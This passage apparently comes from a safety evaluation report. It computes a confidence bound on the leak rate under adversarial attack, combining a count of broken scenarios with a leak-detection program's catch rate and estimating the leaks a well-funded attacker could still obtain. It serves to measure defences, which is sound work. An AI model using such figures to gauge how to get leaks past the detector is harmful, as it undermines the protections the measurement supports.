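The bound in the claim accounts for uncertainty in both the rate of broken scenarios and the program's detection rate. Two broken scenarios in 600 give an upper bound of 1.20% at 97.5% confidence. At the same confidence, catching 297 of 300 known leaks means that the program detects at least 97.1% of real leaks, provided that they are no harder to spot than the known ones. Dividing 1.20% by 0.971 gives 1.24%, or 1.3% after rounding up. Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most the permitted 5%.

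The calculation uses the 600 scenarios, not the nearly 60,000 attempts, because the claim is about new tasks. If the attacker spent up to $40 on each of 10,000 such tasks, the claim would still allow about 130 leaks.
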